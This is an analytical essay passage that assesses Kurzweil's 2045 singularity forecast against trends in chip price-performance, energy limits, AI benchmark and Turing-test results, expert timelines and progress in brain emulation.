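A second route to one condition hardly raises the forecast's chance here, because the other five can still fail. It helps much more when one condition is far less likely than the rest. If five independent conditions each have an 80% chance and the sixth has only 10%, the forecast has about a 3% chance. Adding a second, independent route to the sixth condition with a 50% chance of working raises that condition's chance to 55% and the forecast's to about 18%.

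A list of alternative routes can mislead as easily as a list of conditions. If ten independent routes each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89%. But if all ten need the same missing theory, and that theory has a 30% chance of being found in time, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 30%.

### Adding a deadline

A deadline makes a conjunction harder to satisfy. Suppose that each of the six conditions is certain to hold eventually, and that each has an even chance of doing so by 2045. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold by 2045 is:

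(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

The chance is so low because the last of six conditions to be met is usually met later than a typical one. For an even chance that all six are met by a given year, each must have about an 89% chance of being met by then. If the date for each condition follows a bell curve centred on 2045, with about a two in three chance of falling within ten years of it, the chance that all six are met reaches 50% in about 2057.

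A shared driver also raises the chance that all six conditions are met by 2045. Suppose the driver has an even chance of continuing, and each condition has a 90% chance of being met by then if it continues and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has an even chance on its own, but the chance that all six are met rises from 1.6% to about 27%.

Kurzweil's timetable differs from this example because he expected most of the conditions to be met well before 2045. Brain-scale hardware could have arrived twenty years later than he forecast without delaying the singularity, if nothing else depended on it. But if the merger can only follow superhuman AI, a ten-year delay in the AI leaves ten fewer years to connect brains to machines.

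## Whether computing power is growing as fast as the forecast needs

Computing power is the easiest of the six conditions to check against a timetable, because manufacturers publish their chips' performance and analysts can estimate what buyers pay. According to recent measurements, computing power per dollar for AI work doubles every one and a half to two and a half years. To meet Kurzweil's original date, it would have to double every five or six months from the early 2030s.

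### How fast chips are getting cheaper

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much computing power buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips, on average, in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. After inflation, this grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

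Three years is a short record, but the result is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. It therefore provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

The rate also depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Arithmetic with fewer bits is less exact but faster, and AI programs work well despite the rounding. Epoch AI's index counts an eight-bit operation as half a sixteen-bit one. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues instead measured each precision separately, using chips released from 2007 to 2025.

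| Precision | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| 64-bit, on chips with few 64-bit units | 4.9% | 14.4 years |

Adjusting these figures for inflation would raise them by a few percentage points. The sixteen-bit rate includes a one-time jump, because Nvidia's chips had no sixteen-bit hardware before 2016 and Del Sozzo and colleagues used the older chips' thirty-two-bit performance instead. Sixty-four-bit performance, which some scientists need for physical simulations, has improved much more slowly, and Nvidia's top chips have become slower at it since 2022.

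### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil expected that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), by about 2020 using specialised chips and idle computers, or by 2025 without them. AI chips are specialised, so it is fair to judge them by the earlier date.

At Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ sixteen-bit operations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ four-bit ones. The first figure is slightly high because the newest chips are disproportionately fast at four bits. Five years after the milestone, $1,000 therefore bought between 1% and 4% of the computing power Kurzweil attributed to a human brain. At 1.7 years per doubling, it will buy the full amount between 2034 and 2037.

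A data-centre chip costs more than $1,000, but consumer hardware gives a similar result per dollar. Nvidia launched its RTX 4090 graphics card in 2022 at $1,599. Epoch AI lists its peak speed as 3.3 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations a second, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, excluding the rest of the computer. At thirty-two bits, the speed per $1,000 is about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second.

Whether computing power is growing fast enough for the forecast depends on which estimate of the brain's capacity is used. The table uses the sixteen-bit average and assumes that the doubling time stays at 1.7 years.

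| Estimate of the brain's capacity | Share that $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 | When $1,000 buys all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ cps (Kurzweil in 2024) | About 90% | 2026 |
| 10¹⁶ cps (Kurzweil in 2005) | About 1% | 2037 |
| 10¹⁹ cps (Kurzweil, for copying a particular person) | About a thousandth of 1% | Mid-2050s |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ cps (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | A ten-thousandth of 1% or less | 2060 to 2066 |

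Kurzweil missed the milestone under the estimate he used when he set it. He was about six years late under his newer estimate, but the original is the better test of his forecast. His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that errors of this kind hardly matter. He wrote that underestimating the brain's computing requirements a thousandfold would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and a billionfold error would delay it by about twenty-one. The delays are this short only if growth keeps speeding up. If computing power instead doubles every 1.7 years, a thousandfold error means a delay of seventeen years and a billionfold error a delay of fifty-one.

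### The date recalculated

Kurzweil's original date requires about thirty doublings, which take $1,000 from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps. The table starts them in 2032.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time for thirty doublings | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 months | What Kurzweil's date requires | 12 to 15 years | Mid-2040s |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's rate in 2024 | 40 years | About 2072 |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, all precisions | 51 years | About 2083 |
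| 2 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 60 years | About 2092 |
| 2.5 years | Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 75 years | About 2107 |

Even this is generous, because $1,000 is unlikely to buy 10¹⁷ cps by 2032. At 1.7 years per doubling, it will reach that level between about 2040 and 2043. Reaching 10²⁶ cps from what $1,000 bought at the end of 2025 takes thirty-eight to forty doublings, which at that rate would end in the early 2090s.

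Kurzweil now predicts a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045, which is a smaller increase than he forecast before. If $1,000 buys the computing power of about one human brain today, as his lower estimate implies, the remaining nineteen years allow eleven doublings, or a gain of roughly two thousand times. At that rate, a millionfold gain would take until about 2060.

Better algorithms also lower the cost of AI. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on standard AI tests had been falling five- to tenfold a year, far faster than hardware alone could explain. That may bring human-level AI closer, but it doesn't help the original 2045 calculation, which compares raw computing capacity.

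### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

The computation used to train the leading language models has been growing as fast as Kurzweil's forecast needs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. But the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the doublings. The amount of computation each dollar buys has grown only about 1.4-fold a year, close to the measured improvement in chips.

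The money goes into very large sites. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI says the largest centres now draw almost a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second, so in theory Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 150,000 brains at 10¹⁶ cps each. Even at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, it has the capacity of between one and fifteen brains. The first human-level AI could run in a data centre long before anyone could afford to run it at home, so the hardware for that step of the forecast already exists on every estimate in the table above. However, Kurzweil's estimates cover only the computation needed to run such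 a program, and training it may take far more.

Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend $10¹², a trillion dollars, on computation each year by 2030. That now looks cautious. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of four companies:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
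| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

These sums are only roughly comparable to Kurzweil's trillion, because they include buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses, while his figure covers everyone's spending on computation. If he meant 2005 dollars, the equivalent today is closer to $1.7 trillion. Still, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, three years ahead of his schedule. Spending ten times as much replaces only 3.3 of the thirty doublings, which saves under six years at the current pace.

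Computing power can keep doubling on the same budget if chips keep getting cheaper, but when growth comes from spending, each doubling needs twice the budget, and that money comes out of an income that grows much more slowly. The four companies are already close to the limit of what their income can fund. According to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, they invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than a year earlier, while the cash from their operations grew by only 24%, to $498 billion. Investment took practically all of that cash, up from 64% a year earlier.

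Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in during the third quarter. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over. They have begun borrowing to cover the gap, but they will have to repay that debt. If the four companies kept doubling their spending every year, it would reach about $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the world's economic output.

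AI could earn enough to pay for some of this growth. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in a year, and an economy full of capable AI might grow faster. Under Kurzweil's second level of exponential growth, more money going into the industry should also make chips improve faster. There is little sign of this so far, since price-performance improved from 2023 to 2025 at about the rate implied by the comparison with 2016, even though the chip industry was getting more money from AI than ever. Some of that money has gone into Nvidia's profit margins. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average AI chip, partly because Google pays close to the cost of production. Competition could pass similar savings on to other buyers, but this would be a one-time gain.

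### The limits of silicon

For decades, engineers who made a transistor smaller could also lower its voltage. The energy of each switching operation depends on the square of the voltage, so a chip could hold more transistors, switch them faster and run no hotter. This voltage scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts at its control terminal to change the current tenfold. To pass 100,000 times as much current when on as when off, it therefore needs at least 300 millivolts, whatever its size, and at lower voltages it leaks too much current when off.

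Since then, designers have relied more on extra silicon and power. Nvidia's largest chips approached the maximum area that printing equipment can expose at once, so its Blackwell generation joins separate pieces of silicon into one processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's best data-centre GPU had risen by about 23% a year since 2007, while its power rating rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

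In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the silicon transistor has no real successor. Sanders wrote his doctorate on possible replacements for it. They expect hardware to improve by at most about a hundredfold in fifteen years, or a doubling every 2.3 years, which is at the slow end of Epoch AI's range. Their prediction is therefore only a little worse than the present trend, though it looks low beside Kurzweil's forecast.

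Energy is a much harder obstacle to the original 2045 figure. Kurzweil expected the world to make a billion machines a year, each performing 10²⁶ cps and costing $1,000. Nvidia's B300 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per sixteen-bit operation. At that efficiency, one of Kurzweil's machines would draw about 44 trillion watts, more than twice what humanity now uses from all sources.

Making conventional circuits more efficient can't close this gap. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that reached this minimum and erased only one bit per calculation would need 290 kilowatts to run at 10²⁶ cps, enough for about 300 homes. A billion such machines would use about fifteen times as much energy as the world does now. The 2045 figure therefore requires reversible computing. Kurzweil noted that researchers had demonstrated the principle. But the GPUs in today's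 measurements still erase information, so their progress is no evidence that reversible machines will be cheap or arrive on time.

Memory is also falling behind. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.4 years, but memory capacity and the rate at which data moves in and out of memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Per dollar, both memory measures improved by just 8% to 9% a year. A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so the performance a buyer gets is falling further below the chip's peak speed.

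Kurzweil estimated that a person's working knowledge requires 10¹³ bits of memory, and he expected that much memory to cost $1,000 by about 2018. A B300 AI chip holds about a fifth of that and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than the memory in AI chips, but it delivers data more slowly.

Electricity limits how many chips anyone can use. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the performance per watt of Nvidia's best chips has improved by about 55% a year. If both rates continue, the power that each new batch of chips needs will grow by about 60% a year. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

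Kurzweil expected a new computing paradigm to take over by about now. In 2005 he wrote that researchers had demonstrated all the major requirements of three-dimensional molecular computing, and that chemists would probably grow circuits in flasks instead of printing them in giant factories. Every leading AI chip still uses silicon transistors and is made in such a factory. In 2019 engineers at MIT built a working sixteen-bit processor from carbon nanotubes, his favourite candidate, but it had about 14,000 transistors, compared with 208 billion in a Blackwell chip. Manufacturers do build in three dimensions, mainly in memory, by stacking layers of silicon. This fits more into a small space, but each layer still costs money to make.

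### Whether specialised chips are the next paradigm

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that the sixth paradigm has arrived in a different form. His law never required any particular material. Around the time transistors became harder to shrink, chip designers began adding circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers at low precision, the operation AI uses most. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that these circuits, at sixteen bits, are about ten times as fast as ordinary thirty-two-bit arithmetic. AI programs benefit from the whole tenfold gain, which is more than three doublings.

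This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress ended with voltage scaling. It also fits how Kurzweil counted earlier machines, by what they could calculate rather than how they were built. But numerical precision can't keep falling, because chips have already gone from thirty-two bits to sixteen, eight and four, and only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve twenty-five-fold every five years, which implies a doubling every 1.1 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the claim compares sixteen-bit arithmetic on older chips with four-bit arithmetic on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

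Chips improve more slowly without the special circuits. Epoch AI found that the speed of AI chips at ordinary sixteen-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year. Launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose by about 15% a year, so performance per dollar improved by very roughly 18% a year, doubling about every four years. A 2019 estimate by Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, gave similar doubling times of 4.4 years at thirty-two bits and 3.0 at sixteen, but 1.8 years for sixteen-bit operations that combine a multiplication with an addition. Specialisation looks like a single S-curve on top of a slower trend. Kurzweil had also already allowed for a thousandfold gain from specialised chips when he set the 2020 milestone.

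Price data from the next two or three generations of chips should settle whether another S-curve follows. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), updated yearly, tracks how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. To be on Kurzweil's original path, $1,000 must buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second by about 2032. That is 300 to 1,100 times as much as it bought at the end of 2025, while the current trend would deliver about twelve times as much. A gain of a hundredfold or more, at a fixed precision and with memory keeping pace, would be strong evidence that a new paradigm had taken over. If the gain is closer to tenfold, his original calculation will have failed more than a decade before 2045.

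## Whether human-level software needs an understanding of the brain

The largest data centres probably have enough computing power for a human-level program, so Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 depends on whether anyone can create such a program. He and his best-known critics expected the necessary ideas to come mainly from studying the brain, but disagreed about how long that would take. Engineers then built software far more capable than the critics had thought likely, with almost no help from brain scans.

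### A premise that both sides shared

In Chapter 4 of *The Singularity Is Near*, which covers the software of intelligence and is subtitled "How to Reverse Engineer the Human Brain", Kurzweil explains that AI researchers had relied on other methods because they lacked the tools to model human thought in detail. He believed technology was moving towards imitating nature as instruments for studying it improved, though he knew that aeroplanes do not copy the anatomy of birds. He expected programmers in the 2020s to combine the brain's principles with what AI research had already produced. In Chapter 9, he offers the same plan in reply to the complaint that software lags behind hardware.

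In his interview from about 2001, Kurzweil described the sceptics' worry that a fast computer without the right methods would be only "an extremely fast calculator". He answered that within thirty years researchers would have mathematical models of how every region of the brain works.

Allen and Greaves accepted the link between brain science and AI but disputed Kurzweil's timetable. To meet his dates, they wrote, "we absolutely require a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain. They also considered building an intelligent program from scratch, but thought it a remote prospect.

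A few people at the time questioned the premise that human-level software needs an understanding of the brain. In the 2011 forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, one commenter complained that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. The year before, Chalmers had listed machine learning as a separate route. Neither side in the main dispute gave that route much weight.

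### How engineers built language models

The most capable AI systems of 2026 descend from large language models. Each is a neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the network's weights, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion of them. Training begins with prediction:

1. Engineers collect trillions of words of text and computer code and cut them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
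2. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The training program looks up the token that actually came next and calculates an error, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. The error is 0.69 if p was 50%, and 4.6 if p was 1%.
4. A method known as backpropagation works out how each weight affected the error, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

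Nobody gives the network rules of grammar or a list of facts, but it can't predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well without picking up some chemistry, or the next line of a proof without picking up some mathematics.

A network trained only in this way continues text but often fails to answer questions usefully. Engineers therefore add reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. At first, the rewards came mostly from people, who compared answers and chose the better one. Since about 2024, developers have relied more on tasks that a computer can mark, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers and writing programs that must pass tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct results.

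No step in this process requires a brain scan or a model of a brain region. The networks' basic design does come from neuroscience, but mostly from ideas of the mid-twentieth century. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that learning strengthens the connections between neurons that are active together. Image-recognition networks later borrowed from studies of the visual cortex in cats, and reinforcement learning came partly from experiments on how animals learn.

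Other essential parts came from outside brain research. Kurzweil pointed out that the brain can't learn by backpropagation, because mammals do not seem to have the backward connections it needs. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in 2017 while working on machine translation.

Kurzweil can still claim some credit for preferring programs that learn from data to programs built from handwritten rules. He also saw that machines could copy a learned skill in seconds, as his own company did with speech recognition after training one computer on thousands of hours of recordings. Language models do learn indirectly from human brains, since people wrote the training text, but this is not reverse engineering in Kurzweil's sense. A model can imitate what people write without revealing how their brains produced it.

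### What the models can do

Brain science might turn out to be necessary if these systems were still far from human ability. But researchers often cite three tests of different abilities, and scores on all three have risen quickly.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar task. The system plays simple games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra reached 62.7% in September.

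Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages the information it receives. OpenAI designed some features of that harness, so the lower score is fairer for comparing models. The gap between the scores makes it hard to say how much of the ability comes from the model.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI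 also paid for FrontierMath to be created and has had access to many of its problems. The test also doesn't cover choosing good questions, which is part of a mathematician's work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and calculates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

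METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its set contains too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The 50% success rate is a bigger limitation for comparing models with employees, since few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments.

All three tests use tasks with a clear measure of success, which are also the easiest to train for with reinforcement learning. Their results are strong evidence against Allen and Greaves's view that building AI without a theory of the brain was a remote prospect. They are weaker evidence of how well AI can do work whose quality is hard to score.

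### Passing a Turing test

Until recently, the Turing test looked like a good measure of whether software had reached the human level. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it under controlled conditions in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. The 284 participants, who were psychology students and paid online volunteers, played 1,023 usable games of up to five minutes, typically with only eight messages each.

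| Machine | Share of games in which judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked GPT-4.5 in that role more often than they picked the real people. ELIZA's poor result shows that judges were not simply guessing. In a second experiment with fifteen-minute games, judges mistook GPT-5 for the person 59% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time.

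The need for a persona weakens the result, since Jones and Bergen chose it after trying several prompts. They reply that every program needs some instructions, and that without them the model would admit to being an AI. But the shorter prompt did tell the model that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

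A newer study, Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), dealt with this by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt. They tested the model in Finnish and predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, but it passed. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Many mistook colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human writer.

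These games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each and spent part of the time answering someone else's. The researchers also told the model to match the length of the person's answers, which removed one possible clue. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that judges would do moderately better than chance in a larger sample.

Speech is harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers.

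Turing made a prediction that is easier to meet than the pass criterion. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that his well-known figures of five minutes and 70% come from this prediction. Judges identified the person in 64% of their games against GPT-4.5 without a persona, so even that version met the 70% threshold, about 25 years later than Turing expected.

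Passing the Turing test may not require much intelligence. Only 12% of the games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Judges did best when they typed something strange or told the machine to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure how humanlike a system is rather than how intelligent it is.

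### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor uses a much harder test. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

| | Jones and Bergen | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes for both conversations together | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Students and online volunteers | Three people whom a committee selects |
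| Candidates | One person and one machine | Three people and one machine |
| How the machine passes | Judges do no better than chance at finding the person | It convinces at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness equals or beats that of at least two of the people |

Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, each take one seat on the committee and agree on a third member. They can choose judges who know how language models fail. Two hours also give a judge time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

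Even a machine that imitated humans perfectly could fail a trial by chance. If judges couldn't tell it from the humans and so ranked the four candidates at random, it would finish in the top two about half the time. It would pass slightly more often than that, because ties count in its favour. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the machine must win. Kurzweil can also ask for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money.

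The bet is still open, and neither of the text studies above comes close to meeting its conditions. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which will go to charity, and says that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. He rejected one such claim that year, for the chatbot Eugene Goostman. Forecasters on the site Metaculus think he will probably win. Barnett's question there, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), stood at 85% in October 2025.

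When Kurzweil made the bet, he argued that reverse engineering the brain would produce programs able to think like people. He may win it with a machine built by a different method.

### Is this human-level intelligence?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that predicting text teaches a system too little about the physical world and how to plan actions in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models remain unreliable, especially on problems unlike those in their training. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he disputes the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

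The ARC-AGI-3 scores count somewhat against Marcus, since the games are meant to be unfamiliar. But Astra's lower score is still well below the 100% that people achieve. LeCun's objection is harder to test with text or simple games. A robot that could do ordinary housework in a home it had never seen would be better evidence.

People who think human-level AI is close rely mainly on the trend in time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that if time horizons keep growing at the same rate, AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. The argument is reasonable for well-defined computer work, but it depends on progress there carrying over to other abilities.

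Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things. The August 2028 and October 2032 dates below come from Metaculus's question list of July 2026. The expert dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

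| What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|
| One system passes a fairly easy Turing test, does well on language and school mathematics tests, and quickly learns an old video game (Metaculus, "weakly general AI") | August 2028 |
| An AI passes a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges (Metaculus, October 2025) | May 2029 |
| One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on expert questions and programming (Metaculus, "first general AI system") | October 2032 |
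| AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The dates in the last row are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without this condition, the median date would be later. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

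Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks about right under the easiest of these definitions and about twenty years too early under the hardest. A system could be better than most people at nearly every office job and still not meet the hardest definition because it fell short in one occupation.

### A condition that engineers went around

Kurzweil expected researchers to understand every brain region in detail by about 2025 and, drawing on that knowledge, to build human-level software soon after. Software has come much closer to his schedule than brain research has. His date for human-level AI may therefore prove accurate even though he was largely wrong about how people would get there, and a correct date would be little evidence that brain research follows his law of accelerating returns.

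Allen and Greaves made the opposite mistake. Their complexity brake may describe neuroscience well, but engineers did not have to wait for neuroscience. The weak step in their argument was briefly dismissing AI built from scratch.

The substitution worked partly because people had already put an enormous amount of writing online for their own purposes, and it happened to contain enough information to train a general-purpose program. Engineers could also measure success by what a program did, without knowing why it worked. Neither advantage obviously applies to a device inside a living brain, where no comparable store of data exists and an unexplained failure could injure someone.

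Someone who lowered Kurzweil's odds in 2011 because understanding the brain seemed unlikely would have been too pessimistic about human-level AI. Lowering the odds of the merger for that reason might still have been reasonable, because engineers must know what a brain's signals mean to write information into it. If LeCun is right and language models stall below the human level, brain research could become important to the software again, but so could a method that does not copy the brain.

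## How far brain mapping and emulation have come

Engineers have brought software close to the human level with little help from brain research. Parts of Kurzweil's forecast still depend on that research, some far more than others.

### Understanding a brain and copying a person

Reverse engineering a brain region, in Kurzweil's sense, requires only its basic wiring pattern. To upload a person, researchers must capture whatever details hold that person's memories, skills and personality. Kurzweil estimates that a machine with human-level abilities needs 10¹³ bits of memory and that a copy of an individual needs 10¹⁸ bits, a hundred thousand times as much.

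| Forecast | His date | What it needs from brain science |
|---|---|---|
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | The working principles of each region, under his 2005 plan; perhaps nothing, judging by language models |
| People connect their brains to computers | 2030s | Enough understanding to exchange signals with neurons |
| Someone scans and uploads a person | End of the 2030s | An emulation of that person's whole brain |

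Kurzweil would check an upload with a personal version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the copy from the original. But he thinks sudden copying will be less important than a gradual change, in which people add machine parts to their minds until the biological part hardly matters.

The singularity Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 therefore doesn't require anyone to emulate a brain. If emulation proved impossible, uploading by scanning would fail, but the merger could still happen. The merger would also be in doubt, though, if nobody learned how brain regions work.

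### Three stages that must all succeed

In 2008 the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. It has three parts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). With today's methods, they work roughly as follows:

- **Scanning:** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
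- **Translation:** Software follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers then turn the map into equations that describe how each neuron behaves.
- **Simulation:** A computer solves the equations, while a robotic or simulated body provides sensations and carries out movements.

Emulation is therefore a conjunction of its own, inside the larger one for anyone whose version of the forecast includes uploading:

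P(emulation) = P(scan) × P(translation | scan) × P(simulation | scan and translation)

If the three factors were, for illustration, 90%, 30% and 90%, emulation would have a 24% chance of success. Perfect scanners would raise that only to 27%, because translation would still be at 30%.

The final model also has to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model an emulation, and uses "simulation" for a model that only matches the outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent a memory if asked about a part of their childhood that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

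### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome, or wiring map, isn't enough to run a model. One of the simplest equations for a neuron shows what else researchers need:

τ × dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + Σ wⱼsⱼ(t)

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage and τ sets how quickly it drifts back to rest. The sum adds up the signals sⱼ(t) from the connected neurons, each multiplied by the strength wⱼ of its connection. The strength is negative if the other neuron inhibits this one. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

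The map shows which connection strengths are not zero, and the number of synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) gives a rough idea of how large those strengths are. The map doesn't give the exact strengths, the threshold or τ. Electron microscope images contain little information about molecules, so researchers often have to infer whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

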